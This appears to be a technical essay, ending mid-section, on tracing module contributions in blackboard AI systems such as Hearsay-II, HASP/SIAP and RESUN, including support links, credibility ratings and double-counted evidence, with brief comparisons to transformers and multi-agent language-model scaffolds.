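# Lessons from blackboard systems for tracing contributions in shared workspaces

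## What is a blackboard system, and what does attribution mean in one?

A blackboard system is an artificial-intelligence program in which independent modules solve a problem by reading from and writing to one shared database, the blackboard. The modules do not call one another. Each becomes active when it can add something to the blackboard's current contents, and its addition changes what the others respond to. Engineers have used the design for tasks including sensor interpretation, planning, computer vision and process control.

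*The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) names Hearsay-II as the first blackboard system and dates its evolution to 1971 to 1976, the years of a speech-understanding programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Work on Hearsay-II itself began in 1973 at Carnegie Mellon University, after a simpler predecessor, Hearsay-I. The finished program took spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) reports that the program misread the meaning of 9 percent of the sentences in its final test, which used only 23 new sentences from one speaker.

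In *Blackboard Systems*, Corkill explains the design with an analogy that most introductions use. A group of human specialists sits beside a large blackboard with a problem written on it that none of them can solve alone. Whenever a specialist sees enough on the board to make a contribution, she writes it there, and it may enable another specialist to add something. If several want to write at once, a manager decides whose turn it is. The specialists don't need to know who else is in the room.

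### The four elements

An *entry* is one item on the blackboard. Hearsay-II's entries are hypotheses, such as the guess that the recording begins with the word "give". Each has a label, a start and end time within the utterance, and a numerical credibility rating that estimates how likely the guess is to be correct. Entries may also have support links, which record that one entry backs another.

A *knowledge source* is a module with a condition, which determines when it may act, and an action, which changes the blackboard. The Hearsay-II team wrote about 40 knowledge sources over three years, and the September 1976 configuration used 13 of them. Their tasks ranged from signal processing to grammar, and each could use whatever internal methods suited its task.

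The *blackboard* holds all the entries and arranges them in levels. An entry at one level combines or summarises entries at the level below. For example, a word consists of syllables, and a syllable consists of shorter stretches of sound. Hearsay-II kept only numerical measurements of the signal below the lowest level in the following table, and above the highest level it produced a query for the database of abstracts.

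| Level | What an entry stands for | Knowledge sources that create such entries |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | A run of words that the grammar allows | PARSE, CONCAT |
| Word sequence | A run of words that might form a phrase | WORD-SEQ |
| Word | One vocabulary word at one place in the recording | MOW, VERIFY |
| Syllable | A class of similar syllables | POM |
| Segment | A short stretch of sound with phonetic labels | SEG |

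The *scheduler* chooses which waiting knowledge source acts next. Corkill treats it as essential. He does not count routines that merely share a global database as a blackboard system, because they lack a separate control mechanism.

### One cycle

Suppose POM has just written a new syllable entry. A monitoring program detects the change and checks it against a list of the kinds of change that each knowledge source has registered as relevant. New syllables are listed for MOW, the module that proposes words, so the monitor queues MOW's condition program.

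When the condition program runs, it searches the blackboard for entries that MOW could use. If it finds some, it adds an *activation* of MOW to the queue. An activation is a knowledge source together with the particular entries that triggered it, so ten new syllables can produce ten activations of the same module. Each activation comes with a stimulus frame, which lists the entries that satisfied the condition, and a response frame, which is a rough forecast of what the action will do. In this case, the forecast is that MOW will write word entries somewhere in the syllable's time span.

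The scheduler then computes a priority for every task in the queue and runs the one with the highest. Erman and Lesser (1978) note in *Hearsay-II* that more than 200 tasks were often waiting at once. The priority depends on the two frames and on the state of the blackboard, including how good the best entries are for each stretch of the recording and how long those entries have gone without leading to anything larger. The scheduler uses forecasts to set these priorities and contains no knowledge of speech.

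If MOW's activation ranks highest, its action looks up the syllable in a pronunciation dictionary, rates the words that contain it, and writes a selection of them to the blackboard. The monitor registers these new entries as changes, other conditions enter the queue, and the cycle repeats. The process ends when a module called STOP finds a complete sentence with a good enough rating and no promising alternatives, or when the program runs out of time or memory.

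In practice, the designers let possible actions compete freely to be scheduled only once the system reached word sequences. Erman and colleagues found that ratings at the lower levels were too inaccurate to guide a choice, so the 1976 configuration first completed the segments, then the syllables, then an initial batch of words.

### Why the modules were anonymous

The designers wanted to add, replace and remove knowledge sources without rewriting the rest. In *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, Erman and Lesser (1975) therefore concluded that no knowledge source should be necessary for any other to function, or contain information about which others exist. A knowledge source needs no information about which other source supplied an entry it uses or where the entries it writes will end up.

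HWIM, a speech system that the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built in the same DARPA programme, instead let its modules call each other directly and pass data in formats specific to the modules involved. Anyone reading HWIM's code could see which module supplied data to which. Hearsay-II's design made experiments easier, but its code did not show these connections.

But the designers also needed to know how useful each module was. Erman and Lesser list, as one requirement for such a system, a way to evaluate the roles of the individual knowledge sources. The architecture therefore had to hide the modules from one another while letting its builders tell them apart. This is the problem of attribution, which means assigning responsibility for an output to particular modules or to particular actions they took.

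### Cooperation and competition

In Hearsay-II, the terms "cooperative" and "competitive" describe entries and activations, not whole modules (called knowledge sources). Attribution in these terms therefore cannot sort the modules into those that helped and those that got in the way.

Two entries compete if they are incompatible readings of the same stretch of sound. Erman and colleagues give the example of a listener who cannot tell "till" from "tell" in one place or "rings" from "brings" in another, which leaves four candidate phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". "Till" competes with "tell". "Tell" and "brings" cooperate if they end up in the same phrase. A single module, MOW, could have written all four words, so entries from the same module can compete with each other.

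The same distinction applies to activations, which cooperate if their likely results would combine into a larger or better-supported interpretation and compete if those results would be inconsistent.

Strictly, though, an entry is cooperative if it is part of the solution and competitive if it is not, so nobody can apply the labels with certainty until the run is over. The labels also depend on which solution the program chooses. If it settles on a wrong sentence, every entry in that sentence counts as cooperative, and the correct words left out of it count as competitive. A tally of each module's cooperative acts would then credit modules for helping to build the wrong sentence.

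The definition also doesn't cover the work some modules do by eliminating possibilities. This work may decide the outcome, but it leaves nothing in the solution to count. PARSE can reject a word sequence that breaks the grammar, and in the run that Erman and colleagues describe in detail, STOP switched off several dozen rival entries after the first complete sentence appeared.

### Four questions in one

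In a blackboard system, "Which module is responsible?" is at least four questions, and much of the confusion about attribution comes from answering one of them with evidence about another.

The simplest question of attribution is *authorship*, or which module wrote an entry. Even this can be hard to answer, because several modules may write to the same entry. For example, MOW may create a word, another module called RPOL may set its rating, and VERIFY may later attach it to a phrase. Erman and Lesser describe the standard fields of a hypothesis, which cover its name and level, its ratings, the computing effort already spent on it and its relations to other hypotheses. Their list has no field for the module that created the hypothesis, although any knowledge source could add a field of its own.

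Attribution can also mean *evidence*, the other entries that an entry rests on. Support links exist to record this. Evidence can differ sharply from authorship because a module can reason well from bad material. Erman and Lesser trace the errors of a knowledge source to three origins: its theory may be wrong, the program may implement the theory badly, or other knowledge sources may have supplied faulty data. In the last case, the error comes from the entries that the wrong entry rests on, rather than from its author.

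*Dependence* means that the result would have been different without the module. A record of the actual run cannot establish this alone, because it doesn't show what would have happened in a run without the module. Someone has to remove the module and run the program again, which is called ablation, or have some other good reason to believe what would have happened. Independent modules are easy to remove, but when no module is crucial to the others, many removals may change nothing because another route leads to the same answer. Erman and colleagues count this as a strength, and they report cases in which errors blocked one correct starting point and the program reached the right sentence from another.

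Last comes *control*: why was that module allowed to act, at that moment, when 200 other tasks were waiting? The answer lies in the scheduler's priorities, and those rest on a forecast of the action's value. The actual value of the entry comes too late to explain why the module ran. Other modules can have a hand in the matter as well. WORD-CTL never proposes a word. It writes goals on the blackboard that tell MOW how many words to propose in each part of the recording, and it can raise the number if the search stalls. (Some later systems, such as BB1, put their control plans on a blackboard too.)

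An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A program has a recording of someone saying "the boat sank", and its blackboard already holds segments for the sounds. The program then runs as follows.

1. A syllable module writes an entry for the middle syllable.
2. A quota module raises the number of words that the program may propose for that stretch.
3. A word module, now free to act, reads the syllable and writes two entries, "goat" with a rating of 70 and "boat" with a rating of 65. Both have support links to the syllable.
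4. A consonant module compares the opening sound of "goat" with the segments and cuts its rating to 40.
5. The program takes the best-rated word and outputs "the boat sank".

Another module, a predictor, was in the queue throughout. It proposes nouns that would fit the grammar and tests them directly against the segments. If the word module had not run, the predictor would have written the same two entries with the same ratings.

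Responsibility for "boat" can be assigned in several ways. The word module wrote it, based on the syllable entry from the syllable module. Yet the program would have given the same output without either module, because the predictor needs neither. The output does depend on the consonant module, because without it the program outputs "the goat sank". The quota module wrote no word and supplied no evidence, but it is the reason the word module got its turn. Without the quota module, the only difference would have been which module was named as the author of "boat".

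So each of the four questions has a different module as its answer, even in this ordinary case. The predictor makes this a case of *overdetermination*, in which more than one module could have produced the result and removing any one of them would not change it. The consonant module acted only on the losing entry, so no support link leads from "boat" to that module.

The distinction matters for finding faults. Suppose the speaker had said "goat". The fault would then be in the consonant module, and of the four questions, only dependence would lead someone there. Looking up the author of the wrong word would lead them to repair the word module, which had ranked the two words correctly, and following the support links would lead them to inspect the syllable, which was fine.

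### Two present-day workspaces

Two kinds of system used today also have many modules that communicate through a shared workspace, and the same four questions apply to them.

One is the *transformer*, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector passes through a series of layers. A layer normally contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Each head or MLP reads the current vector, computes an output of the same length, and adds it to the vector. The running total is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added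 at that position, and the model converts it into a score for each possible next token. In blackboard terms, the heads and MLPs are the modules and the residual stream is the workspace. But the stream has no support links and no separate entries, since every contribution goes into the same sum. The standard design also has no scheduler, because every component runs in a fixed order. A transformer is therefore not a blackboard system by Corkill's standard, and the answer to the question of control is mostly that a module acted because it was next in the order.

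The other is a team of language-model agents. An agent here is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, with instructions and with tools such as web search or a code interpreter. An *agent scaffold* is the software that joins several agents, their tools and their shared memory into one system. The shared memory may be a running conversation, a folder of files, a task list or a mix of these. One agent writes a plan, another reads it and writes code, and a third reads the code and writes a review. This is much closer to Hearsay-II. The entries are separate items that a person can read, and a fixed order of turns, a set of rules or another language model does the scheduler's job. A scaffold can also label each entry with the name of the agent that wrote it, so authorship is known. The label doesn't show which earlier entries the agent relied on, whether the team would have reached the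 same result without that agent, or why it had the turn.

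## What could the links between entries show about a conclusion?

The most direct way to see what a conclusion is based on is to follow its support links backwards. In Hearsay-II, these links lead down through the levels to the segments of sound. Erman and colleagues treat the top entry together with its "recursive supports" as the solution to a speech problem.

A conclusion's *support tree* consists of the final entry, the entries it links to, the entries those link to, and so on down to entries with no further links. Identifying the author of each entry in the tree shows which modules contributed. Hearsay-II's entries had no standard field for the author, but an entry's level narrows the author down to one or two modules, and if there are two, a record of the order of events shows which one wrote it.

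### One sentence, step by step

Erman and colleagues describe how the program processed one spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. The speaker wants to narrow an earlier list of papers to those by those two authors. The table gives the main steps, with credibility ratings (from 0 to 100) in brackets. It omits the markers for the start and end of the recording, which the grammar treats as words.

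| Step | Knowledge source | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SEG | Wrote segments of sound, each scored against 98 phonetic labels |
| 2–3 | WORD-CTL, WORD-SEQ-CTL | Wrote goals for how many words and word sequences to propose |
| 4 | POM | Wrote competing syllables for each position |
| 5 | MOW | Wrote 90 words, four of them correct: "are", "by", "and", "Feldman" |
| 6 | WORD-SEQ | Wrote "are" (97), "and Feldman" (90), "eight" (85), "Shaw and Marvin" (75) |
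| 7–10 | PARSE | Turned each of these into a phrase with the same rating |
| 11 | PREDICT, VERIFY | Found 15 words that could follow "are", including "Reddy" (85) and "any" (65) |
| 12–13 | CONCAT | Wrote "are Reddy" (91) and "are any" (86) |
| 14 | PREDICT, VERIFY | Found 24 words that could precede "and Feldman", led by "Feigenbaum" (80) |
| 16 | CONCAT | Wrote "Feigenbaum and Feldman" (85) |
| 17 | PREDICT, VERIFY | Found seven words that could come before that, led by "by" (80) |
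| 18 | CONCAT | Wrote "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" (84) |
| 23 | PREDICT, VERIFY | Found five words that could come before that, led by "any" (65) |
| 25 | CONCAT | Wrote the complete sentence (85) |
| 26 | STOP | Switched off several dozen rivals |
| 27–37 | PREDICT, VERIFY, CONCAT | Tried other continuations of "are" |
| 38 | STOP | Accepted the sentence |
| 39 | SEMANT | Turned it into a database query |

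PREDICT uses the grammar to propose words, and VERIFY checks them against the recording. At step 11, PREDICT listed the 292 words that the grammar allows after "are", and VERIFY rejected 277 of them.

At step 25, the word "any" and the phrase "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" triggered CONCAT, which joined them. Because "any" was also the last word of the phrase "are any", CONCAT took a shortcut and joined the two phrases directly, forming a complete sentence. Mergers like this happened in about half of the runs with this grammar, and about 80 percent of them produced correct entries.

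### Reading the tree backwards

The published diagram of the run shows the entries without their links. However, the description of each step lists the entries that the action used, which is enough to rebuild the tree:

- "are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman" (CONCAT, 85)
  - "are any" (CONCAT, 86)
    - "are", as a phrase (PARSE, 97)
      - "are", as a word sequence (WORD-SEQ, 97)
        - "are", as a word (MOW)
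    - "any" (VERIFY, 65)
  - "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" (CONCAT, 84)
    - "by" (MOW, 80)
    - "Feigenbaum and Feldman" (CONCAT, 85)
      - "Feigenbaum" (VERIFY, 80)
      - "and Feldman", as a phrase (PARSE, 90)
        - "and Feldman", as a word sequence (WORD-SEQ, 90)
          - "and" (MOW)
          - "Feldman" (MOW)

Below MOW's words are POM's syllables, and below those are SEG's segments. VERIFY's words rest on the segments directly.

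If "Feigenbaum" had been a mistake, an engineer could have used the tree to trace it to VERIFY and to the sound between 0.72 and 1.50 seconds. The tree also shows that MOW, which wrote 90 words, supplied only four of the six in the answer, and that the program recovered the other two by working outwards from phrases it already had.

Of the 13 knowledge sources, SEG, POM, MOW, WORD-SEQ, PARSE, VERIFY and CONCAT have entries in the tree. SEMANT is absent because it acted on the finished answer. The other five absent sources all influenced which answer the system reached. PREDICT proposed both words that MOW had missed, but it recorded its proposals as an attribute of the phrase instead of creating an entry. WORD-CTL and WORD-SEQ-CTL set quotas. RPOL computed the ratings immediately after every action that created or changed an entry. STOP removed rivals and ended the search.

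The tree also differs from a list of triggers, because its links show what the conclusion is made of rather than what prompted the action. The entries "any" and "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" triggered step 25, but the sentence rests on "are any", which was not one of the triggers.

### What HASP/SIAP and AGE recorded

HASP was a program for identifying ships from underwater sound. A team from Stanford University and the company Systems Control Technology began programming it in 1973 and adapted Hearsay-II's blackboard. SIAP, its successor from 1976, added automatic signal processing. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) describes a fuller record than Hearsay-II's.

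In HASP/SIAP, knowledge sources created the links between entries. Each link pointed indirectly to the knowledge source that had created it, so a reader could find out which one had used the evidence. Links also had a direction. A *reduction link* ran from a lower level to a higher one and meant that the data below were the reason for an entry. An *expectation link* ran downwards and meant that the program had proposed the entry because of an existing higher-level entry. In the speech example, this distinction would have helped to separate the program's reason for looking for "any", which was the phrase "are", from its reason for accepting it, which was the sound.

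The program also kept a list of events, each recording a change to the blackboard and the rule that made it. This was possible because HASP/SIAP's knowledge sources consisted of IF-THEN rules. For example, one rule assigns a new segment to an old line on the sonar display if their characteristics match and the line's source fell silent less than 30 minutes ago.

Nii and colleagues print part of one result, in which the program had detected a ship, Vessel-1, and rated four possible classes for it. The Cherry class rated highest at 8.4, followed by Iris at 6.9. The evidence for Vessel-1 was two sources of noise, each supported by a set of harmonics, and each set by lines in the sonar display. One source had just appeared, based on a single new line. The program assigned it to the same ship because the two sources were related by a known mechanical ratio, like that between a shaft and a propeller.

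The summary for the user covered the changes since the last processing cycle. It reported the new line and the source inferred from it, then the ratio, and then the new ratings. It also listed expected evidence that was missing, which a support tree has no place to record. For example, a Cherry-class ship should show a particular property in its propeller noise, and the program had not yet observed it.

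The printed sample names no knowledge sources. The program's users were sonar analysts, who wanted the reasons for believing a ship was present, one ship at a time and with only the important steps. The team therefore abandoned the plain backward trace and wrote another knowledge source to select events from the history. The MITRE Corporation compared the program with two expert analysts in three experiments between December 1976 and March 1978, but these tested how well it detected and classified ships, not whether its explanations gave the right reasons.

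AGE, a system-building tool from Stanford, gave people writing new programs a ready-made way to keep records. Nii and Aiello (1979), in *AGE (Attempt to Generalize)*, describe it as a software laboratory that would make the methods of knowledge engineering explicit. It could already build blackboard programs, and it included interfaces for debugging and explanation and facilities for recording a run's history. But a general tool can record only the events that pass through its own routines, and much of the work in a blackboard system happens outside them.

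### Work that stayed inside a module

Corkill notes that rule-based systems are also modular, but their modules are individual rules, whereas a knowledge source performs a relatively large computation. A single support link can therefore represent a lot of reasoning.

Most of Hearsay-II's knowledge sources did this reasoning in private data structures. WORD-SEQ had a table showing, for every ordered pair of words in the vocabulary, whether the second could follow the first. MOW and VERIFY both used a procedure called WIZARD, which held a network of possible pronunciations for each word and searched it for the path closest to the recorded segments. The result reached the blackboard as a word with a start time, an end time and a rating. The path did not become linked entries, so following the links would not show which part of a word had matched badly.

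MOW's private store makes it uncertain which module produced "any" and "Feigenbaum". MOW typically generated about 50 candidate words for each syllable position, posted some of them and kept the rest in the store. When VERIFY checked a predicted word, it looked first for an existing entry, then in MOW's store, and only then ran WIZARD itself. So VERIFY may have worked out "Feigenbaum" from the sound, or it may have retrieved a candidate that MOW had found earlier but not posted. The published steps don't show which happened. If VERIFY retrieved the word, much of the credit assigned to VERIFY in the tree should go to MOW. The store also let MOW pass candidates to VERIFY without using the blackboard, although the system's modules were meant to communicate only through it.

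One extra field on each word, recording which of the three checks had succeeded, would have closed this gap.

The rest of the private work is harder to expose. Erman and colleagues report that attempts to force it into the blackboard's format "either failed completely or caused intolerable performance degradation". The slowdown is understandable, since every write to the blackboard can wake other modules and add tasks to the queue. To that extent the limit comes from the design, because a blackboard is a means of communication between modules and a poor place for each module's own arithmetic. A passive log that no other module reads would have avoided much of the slowdown, so the failed attempts are not evidence against keeping one. But each module's part of the log would have had a different format, and only someone who understood WIZARD could have read WIZARD's part.

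SIAP had a more serious case. In one of MITRE's experiments, it reported significantly more contacts (detected vessels) than the human analysts did. The signal-processing program that the project's sponsor had required the team to use caused this by breaking wide lines in the sound spectrum into erratic groups of narrow ones. Tracing back from a surplus contact would have ended at these narrow lines, which looked like ordinary data. Nii and colleagues report that a later experiment was needed to identify the cause. The team then largely removed the problem by adding rules to the knowledge source that formed the lines, although the fault had arisen before that knowledge source ran.

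### Several modules, one entry

By the end of step 11, the phrase "are" had at least four contributors. PARSE created it, RPOL rated it, PREDICT attached a list of possible next words, and VERIFY attached the words that passed its test. CONCAT could also have marked the phrase as rejected if all the predictions had failed. A support link to "are" points to the entry as a whole and does not distinguish between these changes.

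Better records can close this gap. Every change has an author when it happens, so the system only needs to save the author, the time and the old value. HASP/SIAP's event list did most of this by storing each change with the rule that made it.

The histories on HASP/SIAP's entries were less complete. The program added a new time marker to an entry when a value changed, but not when only the value's weight changed. In one example, two successive markers for a noise source are two hours apart. At the first, the source is either a Cherry propeller with a weight of 6.0 or a Poppy propeller with a weight of 2.5. At the second, only the Cherry propeller remains, at 7.5. The weights may have changed several times in between, but the entry alone does not show this. Even a complete log would not show how much of the final number to credit to each module, because a combined rating does not keep the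 parts separate.

### Rivals outside the tree

The support tree for "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" contains the word "by". It doesn't explain why the program chose "by" over "about". The phrase "Feigenbaum and Feldman" supported both readings, as well as two others that CONCAT built:

| Word before "Feigenbaum and Feldman" | Word's rating | Rating of the resulting phrase | Best word found to come before it |
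|---|---|---|---|
| "by" | 80 | 84 | "any" (65) |
| "about" | 75 | 83 | "what" (10) |
| "cite" | 70 | 83 | "these" (25) |
| "not" | 75 | 83 | None: no search appears in the run |

The four phrases were almost tied. "By" came out ahead mainly because the program found a plausible word to put before it but only poor ones for "about" and "cite". The tree doesn't include those poor candidates, so it shows only half of the comparison.

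The word "any" is a more striking case. The ratings favored "Reddy" over "any" by 85 to 65, and "are Reddy" over "are any" by 91 to 86. After the complete sentence appeared, the program spent most of steps 27 to 37 trying to extend "Reddy". It got as far as "are Reddy cited by", rated 80, where the only possible next word was rated 30. That failure is a large part of the case for "any", but none of those eleven steps left an entry in the answer's support tree.

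Hearsay-II wrote these rivals on the blackboard, so they could be compared, but it did not record which alternatives each chosen entry had been preferred to. *HEARSAY-III* (Balzer, Erman and colleagues, 1980) describes a general-purpose successor with an entry for this purpose, the *Choice Set*. It holds the place of a decision that the program has not yet made and lists the alternatives, and other modules can build on it in the meantime. A module can select an alternative either irrevocably or in a separate context, and a separate context lets the program go back and choose another.

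A record like this would have supplied much of the missing information. It would have shown that "by" was chosen over "about", though explaining why would still require the later steps in which "about" failed. Choice Sets also work best when all the alternatives would fit in the same place. For a program that turns English into formal specifications, Balzer and colleagues give the example "After receiving the message, the imp passes it to the host". This could describe a step in an existing procedure or a separate rule triggered when a message arrives. The two readings belong in different parts of the specification, so there is no convenient place for a Choice Set, and the program has to pursue them in parallel contexts.

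Other rivals never became entries, such as the 277 words that VERIFY rejected after "are". Even the published account of the run contradicts itself about a branch that failed. In its list of steps, VERIFY accepts "nine" after "eight" with a rating of 80, but according to the commentary, the program dropped "eight" because none of the predicted words matched the sound. A log of every rejection and its reason could have shown which version is correct, but the answer's support links cannot, because "eight" is not in the answer's tree.

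### Actions that never ran

Because of the scheduler's choices, some possible contributions were never made. At step 10, PARSE accepted "Shaw and Marvin" as a phrase, which queued an action for PREDICT to look for neighbouring words. The action never ran because the work on "are" and "and Feldman" was going well.

Hearsay-II's support links cover only actions that produced something. Hearsay-III could have provided a better record here too, because it made each waiting action an entry on a second blackboard used for scheduling. Scheduling modules could attach priorities to these entries and react to new ones. A saved copy of that blackboard would show that an action had been waiting, what had triggered it and its priority. Balzer and colleagues wanted this for better scheduling and did not present it as a means of explanation. At the time, they had tested the framework on only two small puzzles,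 one in arithmetic and one in code-breaking.

A record of the queue could not show what PREDICT and VERIFY would have found next to "Shaw and Marvin". The waiting action comes with a forecast of the kind of change it might make, but the actual words do not exist until it runs. This part of the gap is inherent in the design, since a scheduler saves time by leaving most possible actions undone.

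## Why did a single credibility rating hide who contributed what?

Support links show which entries a conclusion rests on, but not how strongly each one counted. Hearsay-II kept that information in each entry's credibility rating. The STOP module, for example, used these ratings to decide which rival entries to switch off. Several modules could influence a rating, and the number alone didn't show which ones had, or by how much.

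### How RPOL calculated a rating

Erman and Lesser describe how RPOL, the knowledge source that set the ratings, combined the rating information that other knowledge sources had left on an entry with the ratings of the entries linked to it.

A word's credibility rating was based mainly on a score from WIZARD, the procedure that compares a word's possible pronunciations with the recorded segments. A phrase's rating was based mainly on the ratings of its words, so a change to a word also affected every phrase that contained it.

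Erman and colleagues call the rules for combining ratings "ad hoc" and the scale arbitrary, so a rating of 85 doesn't mean an 85 percent chance of being right. Their example run does show how the rules behaved:

| New phrase | Ratings of its two parts | Rating of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| "are Reddy" | "are" 97, "Reddy" 85 | 91 |
| "are Hugh" | "are" 97, "Hugh" 55 | 83 |
| "not Feigenbaum and Feldman" | "not" 75, "Feigenbaum and Feldman" 85 | 83 |
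| The complete sentence | "are any" 86, "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" 84 | 85 |

In this run, the rating of each phrase that CONCAT built fell within the range of its two parts' ratings, as a weighted average would.

An average rating doesn't show which part of a phrase is weak. "Are Hugh" and "not Feigenbaum and Feldman" are both rated 83, but the first combines a very good word with a poor one, "Hugh", while the second combines two fairly good parts. Someone who saw only the ratings would have no reason to suspect "Hugh".

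A single rating also hides agreement. In the team's experience, a phrase formed by merging two others was more credible than either of them. Yet the complete sentence, formed by such a merger, was rated 85, while one of its parts was rated 86. The scheduler partly compensated by also considering length. It preferred "Feigenbaum", rated 80, to "Reddy", rated 85, because "Feigenbaum" covered much more of the recording.

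Nobody could work back from RPOL's total to its inputs. In the earlier example, the final rating of 40 for "goat" doesn't show that the consonant module had cut it from 70. The inputs themselves may have survived, since other modules left their rating information on the entry and the links led to the rest.

### How reliable were the word ratings?

MOW's entries were informative but weak. Erman and colleagues report that they included only about 75 percent of the words spoken. When the correct word was there, it ranked about 4.5 on average, against some 20 incorrect words for roughly the same stretch of sound. A random order would have put it about 11th. Erman and Lesser give a slightly better figure for the same configuration, with the correct word ranked about third against 5 to 25 competitors.

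So in a typical case, two to four wrong words had higher ratings than the right one. If an engineer had measured MOW's contribution by adding up the ratings of its entries, most of the total would have come from words the speaker had not said.

Ratings became more useful once several words had to fit together. Teams at the Stanford Research Institute and at Bolt Beranek and Newman, which built HWIM, tried starting from promising words anywhere in the recording and working outwards. Both found this worse than some forms of working from left to right, whereas the Hearsay-II team found it clearly better. Erman and colleagues attribute the conflict to the ratings of the starting points. Hearsay-II started from sequences of words, while the other two teams started from single words. Hearsay-II also did worse when it started from single words.

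### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between modules doesn't raise an averaged rating. A rule that lets agreement raise the rating works only if the modules that agree have separate evidence.

Suppose two modules each have a confidence of 0.7 that a word is "boat". One common rule, called *noisy-or*, multiplies the chances that each has failed (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a probability of 0.91 that the word is right. This rule suits cases in which each module has a 70 percent chance of having established the word and a failed attempt is not evidence for or against it.

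Often, though, 0.7 means that a module picks the right one of two equally likely words 70 percent of the time. In that case 0.91 is too high, because it counts cases in which only one module is right, and agreement rules those out. Both modules are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. By Bayes' rule with even starting odds, the chance that they are right when they agree is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

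Both calculations assume that the modules' errors are independent. If the modules use the same evidence and always reach the same conclusion, they are both right 70 percent of the time and both wrong the rest. The second module's conclusion then adds no information, so the confidence should stay at 0.7.

*Determining Confidence When Integrating Contributions from Multiple Agents* (Becker and Corkill, 2007) describes three programs that watch a coin toss. Each reports the correct side 80 percent of the time, and all three report heads. The programs are simple simulations that use a random-number generator to determine when their reports are wrong. If each generator starts from a different seed, the errors are independent and the combined confidence should be 0.985. If all three use the same seed, they make identical mistakes and the confidence should be 0.8, even though the reports look the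 same.

| How the reports combine | Two reports at 0.7 | Three reports at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-or, independent | 0.91 | 0.992 |
| Bayes' rule, independent | 0.845 | 0.985 |
| Fully shared evidence | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If two agreeing reports, each rated 0.7, are independent, Bayes' rule gives them a combined credibility of 0.845. Even a one-in-four chance that the second report repeats the first lowers this to about 0.79.

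Shared evidence also makes it harder to divide the credit. Suppose two modules each report with a confidence of 0.7, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 7/3, and dividing by 7/3 removes its effect. If they rest on exactly the same evidence, the first multiplies the odds by 7/3 and the second by 1, so whichever module reported first gets all the credit.

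### Did VERIFY give a second opinion on MOW's words?

MOW found words by working upwards from syllables, and VERIFY checked words that the grammar had predicted. If both accept "by", their agreement may seem like stronger evidence for the word than it is.

But both depended on the same acoustic segments and took their acoustic scores from WIZARD. When the word was already on the blackboard, VERIFY checked that it met the neighbouring phrase at a plausible point in time, and then marked it as verified. It did not compare the whole word with the sound again.

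If SEG had mislabelled the segments, both modules could have accepted the same wrong word. With each module rating the word 0.7, combining the ratings as if they were independent would give 0.845 or 0.91, depending on the formula, when the acoustic evidence justified only 0.7. An engineer could have seen from the support links that the modules shared segments, but not that both relied on WIZARD.

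The example run suggests that Hearsay-II avoided this mistake. At step 11, VERIFY accepted "any" as a word that could follow "are", with a rating of 65. At step 23, it accepted the same entry again as a word that could come before "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", and the rating was still 65.

That avoided counting the sound twice, but it left out new evidence. Only ten of the 1,011 vocabulary words could come before "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" at that point, and "any" was one of them. This evidence came from the grammar and from a different part of the recording. A better rating for "any" would have included its acoustic match once and added something for fitting the phrases on both sides. To calculate it, RPOL would have needed information about the evidence behind each acceptance.

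HWIM used a more formal method. Its designers measured how each knowledge source performed on test data, used the results to calibrate its ratings, and combined the ratings with Bayes' rule. Calibration gives a score the same meaning whichever module produces it. Erman and colleagues note that this made modules easier to add and change, but someone has to collect statistics for each new module. Calibration also cannot by itself prevent double counting, because a module's record of successes doesn't show whether it fails on the same recordings as another module.

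### Recording the reasons for doubt

Another repair is to store the reasons for uncertainty next to the number. Carver and Lesser, in *A New Framework for Sensor Interpretation*, describe RESUN, a system that they tested on simulated aircraft monitoring. Its entries include vehicle positions, tracks that join positions into a path, and missions that explain the tracks. Each entry has a list of symbolic *sources of uncertainty*, which belong to seven classes:

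| Class | What it records |
|---|---|
| Partial evidence | Some support, or an explanation, is still missing |
| Possible alternative support | Other evidence might fill the same role |
| Possible alternative explanation | Something else might explain the entry |
| Alternative extension | A rival version of the same entry exists |
| Negative evidence | The program looked for support or an explanation and found none |
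| Uncertain constraint | The program cannot yet confirm a condition that the inference needs |
| Uncertain evidence | An entry that this one relies on is itself uncertain |

Carver and Lesser give an example in which the program needs to be more certain of a track, Track1. The list shows that a rival, Track2, could explain some of the same data. The rest of Track2's data might be a ghost (a false detection). The program therefore tests for a ghost, because confirming one would make Track2 less credible and Track1 more credible. It could not have identified this test from a low rating on Track1 alone.

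RESUN still calculates an overall belief, but it also reports how much each class of uncertainty contributes. This breakdown distinguishes a track that nobody has investigated from one for which a search found nothing, even though both may have low ratings. RESUN can also assign a high belief to a vehicle's existence while leaving its identity uncertain, because it keeps rival versions together under one entry.

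This keeps the contributions of the *evidence* largely separable. An item such as "uncertain support" identifies the position entry that causes the doubt but not the module that wrote it, so an engineer would still need a record of authorship. The program also doesn't copy doubts upwards automatically. A track carries only a marker for the uncertainty in its positions, and a reader has to follow it to find the reasons.

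The numerical belief ratings remain a weak point. Carver and Lesser write their own evaluation functions for each application because the evidence is not independent enough for Bayes' rule or Dempster's rule, another formula for combining evidence. None of the seven classes covers two pieces of support that come from the same data. An engineer could find such an overlap by following the links, but the function that calculates the belief would have to allow for it.

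The other drawback is that RESUN needs a planner for control. A list of doubts is useful only if something acts on it, so the planner chooses a doubt, sets a goal to resolve it and selects a method. *A Planner for the Control of Problem-Solving Systems* (Carver and Lesser, 1993) treats this as a substantial, separate research problem. A project that needs only attribution could keep the lists and leave out the planner.

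### Putting probabilities on the blackboard

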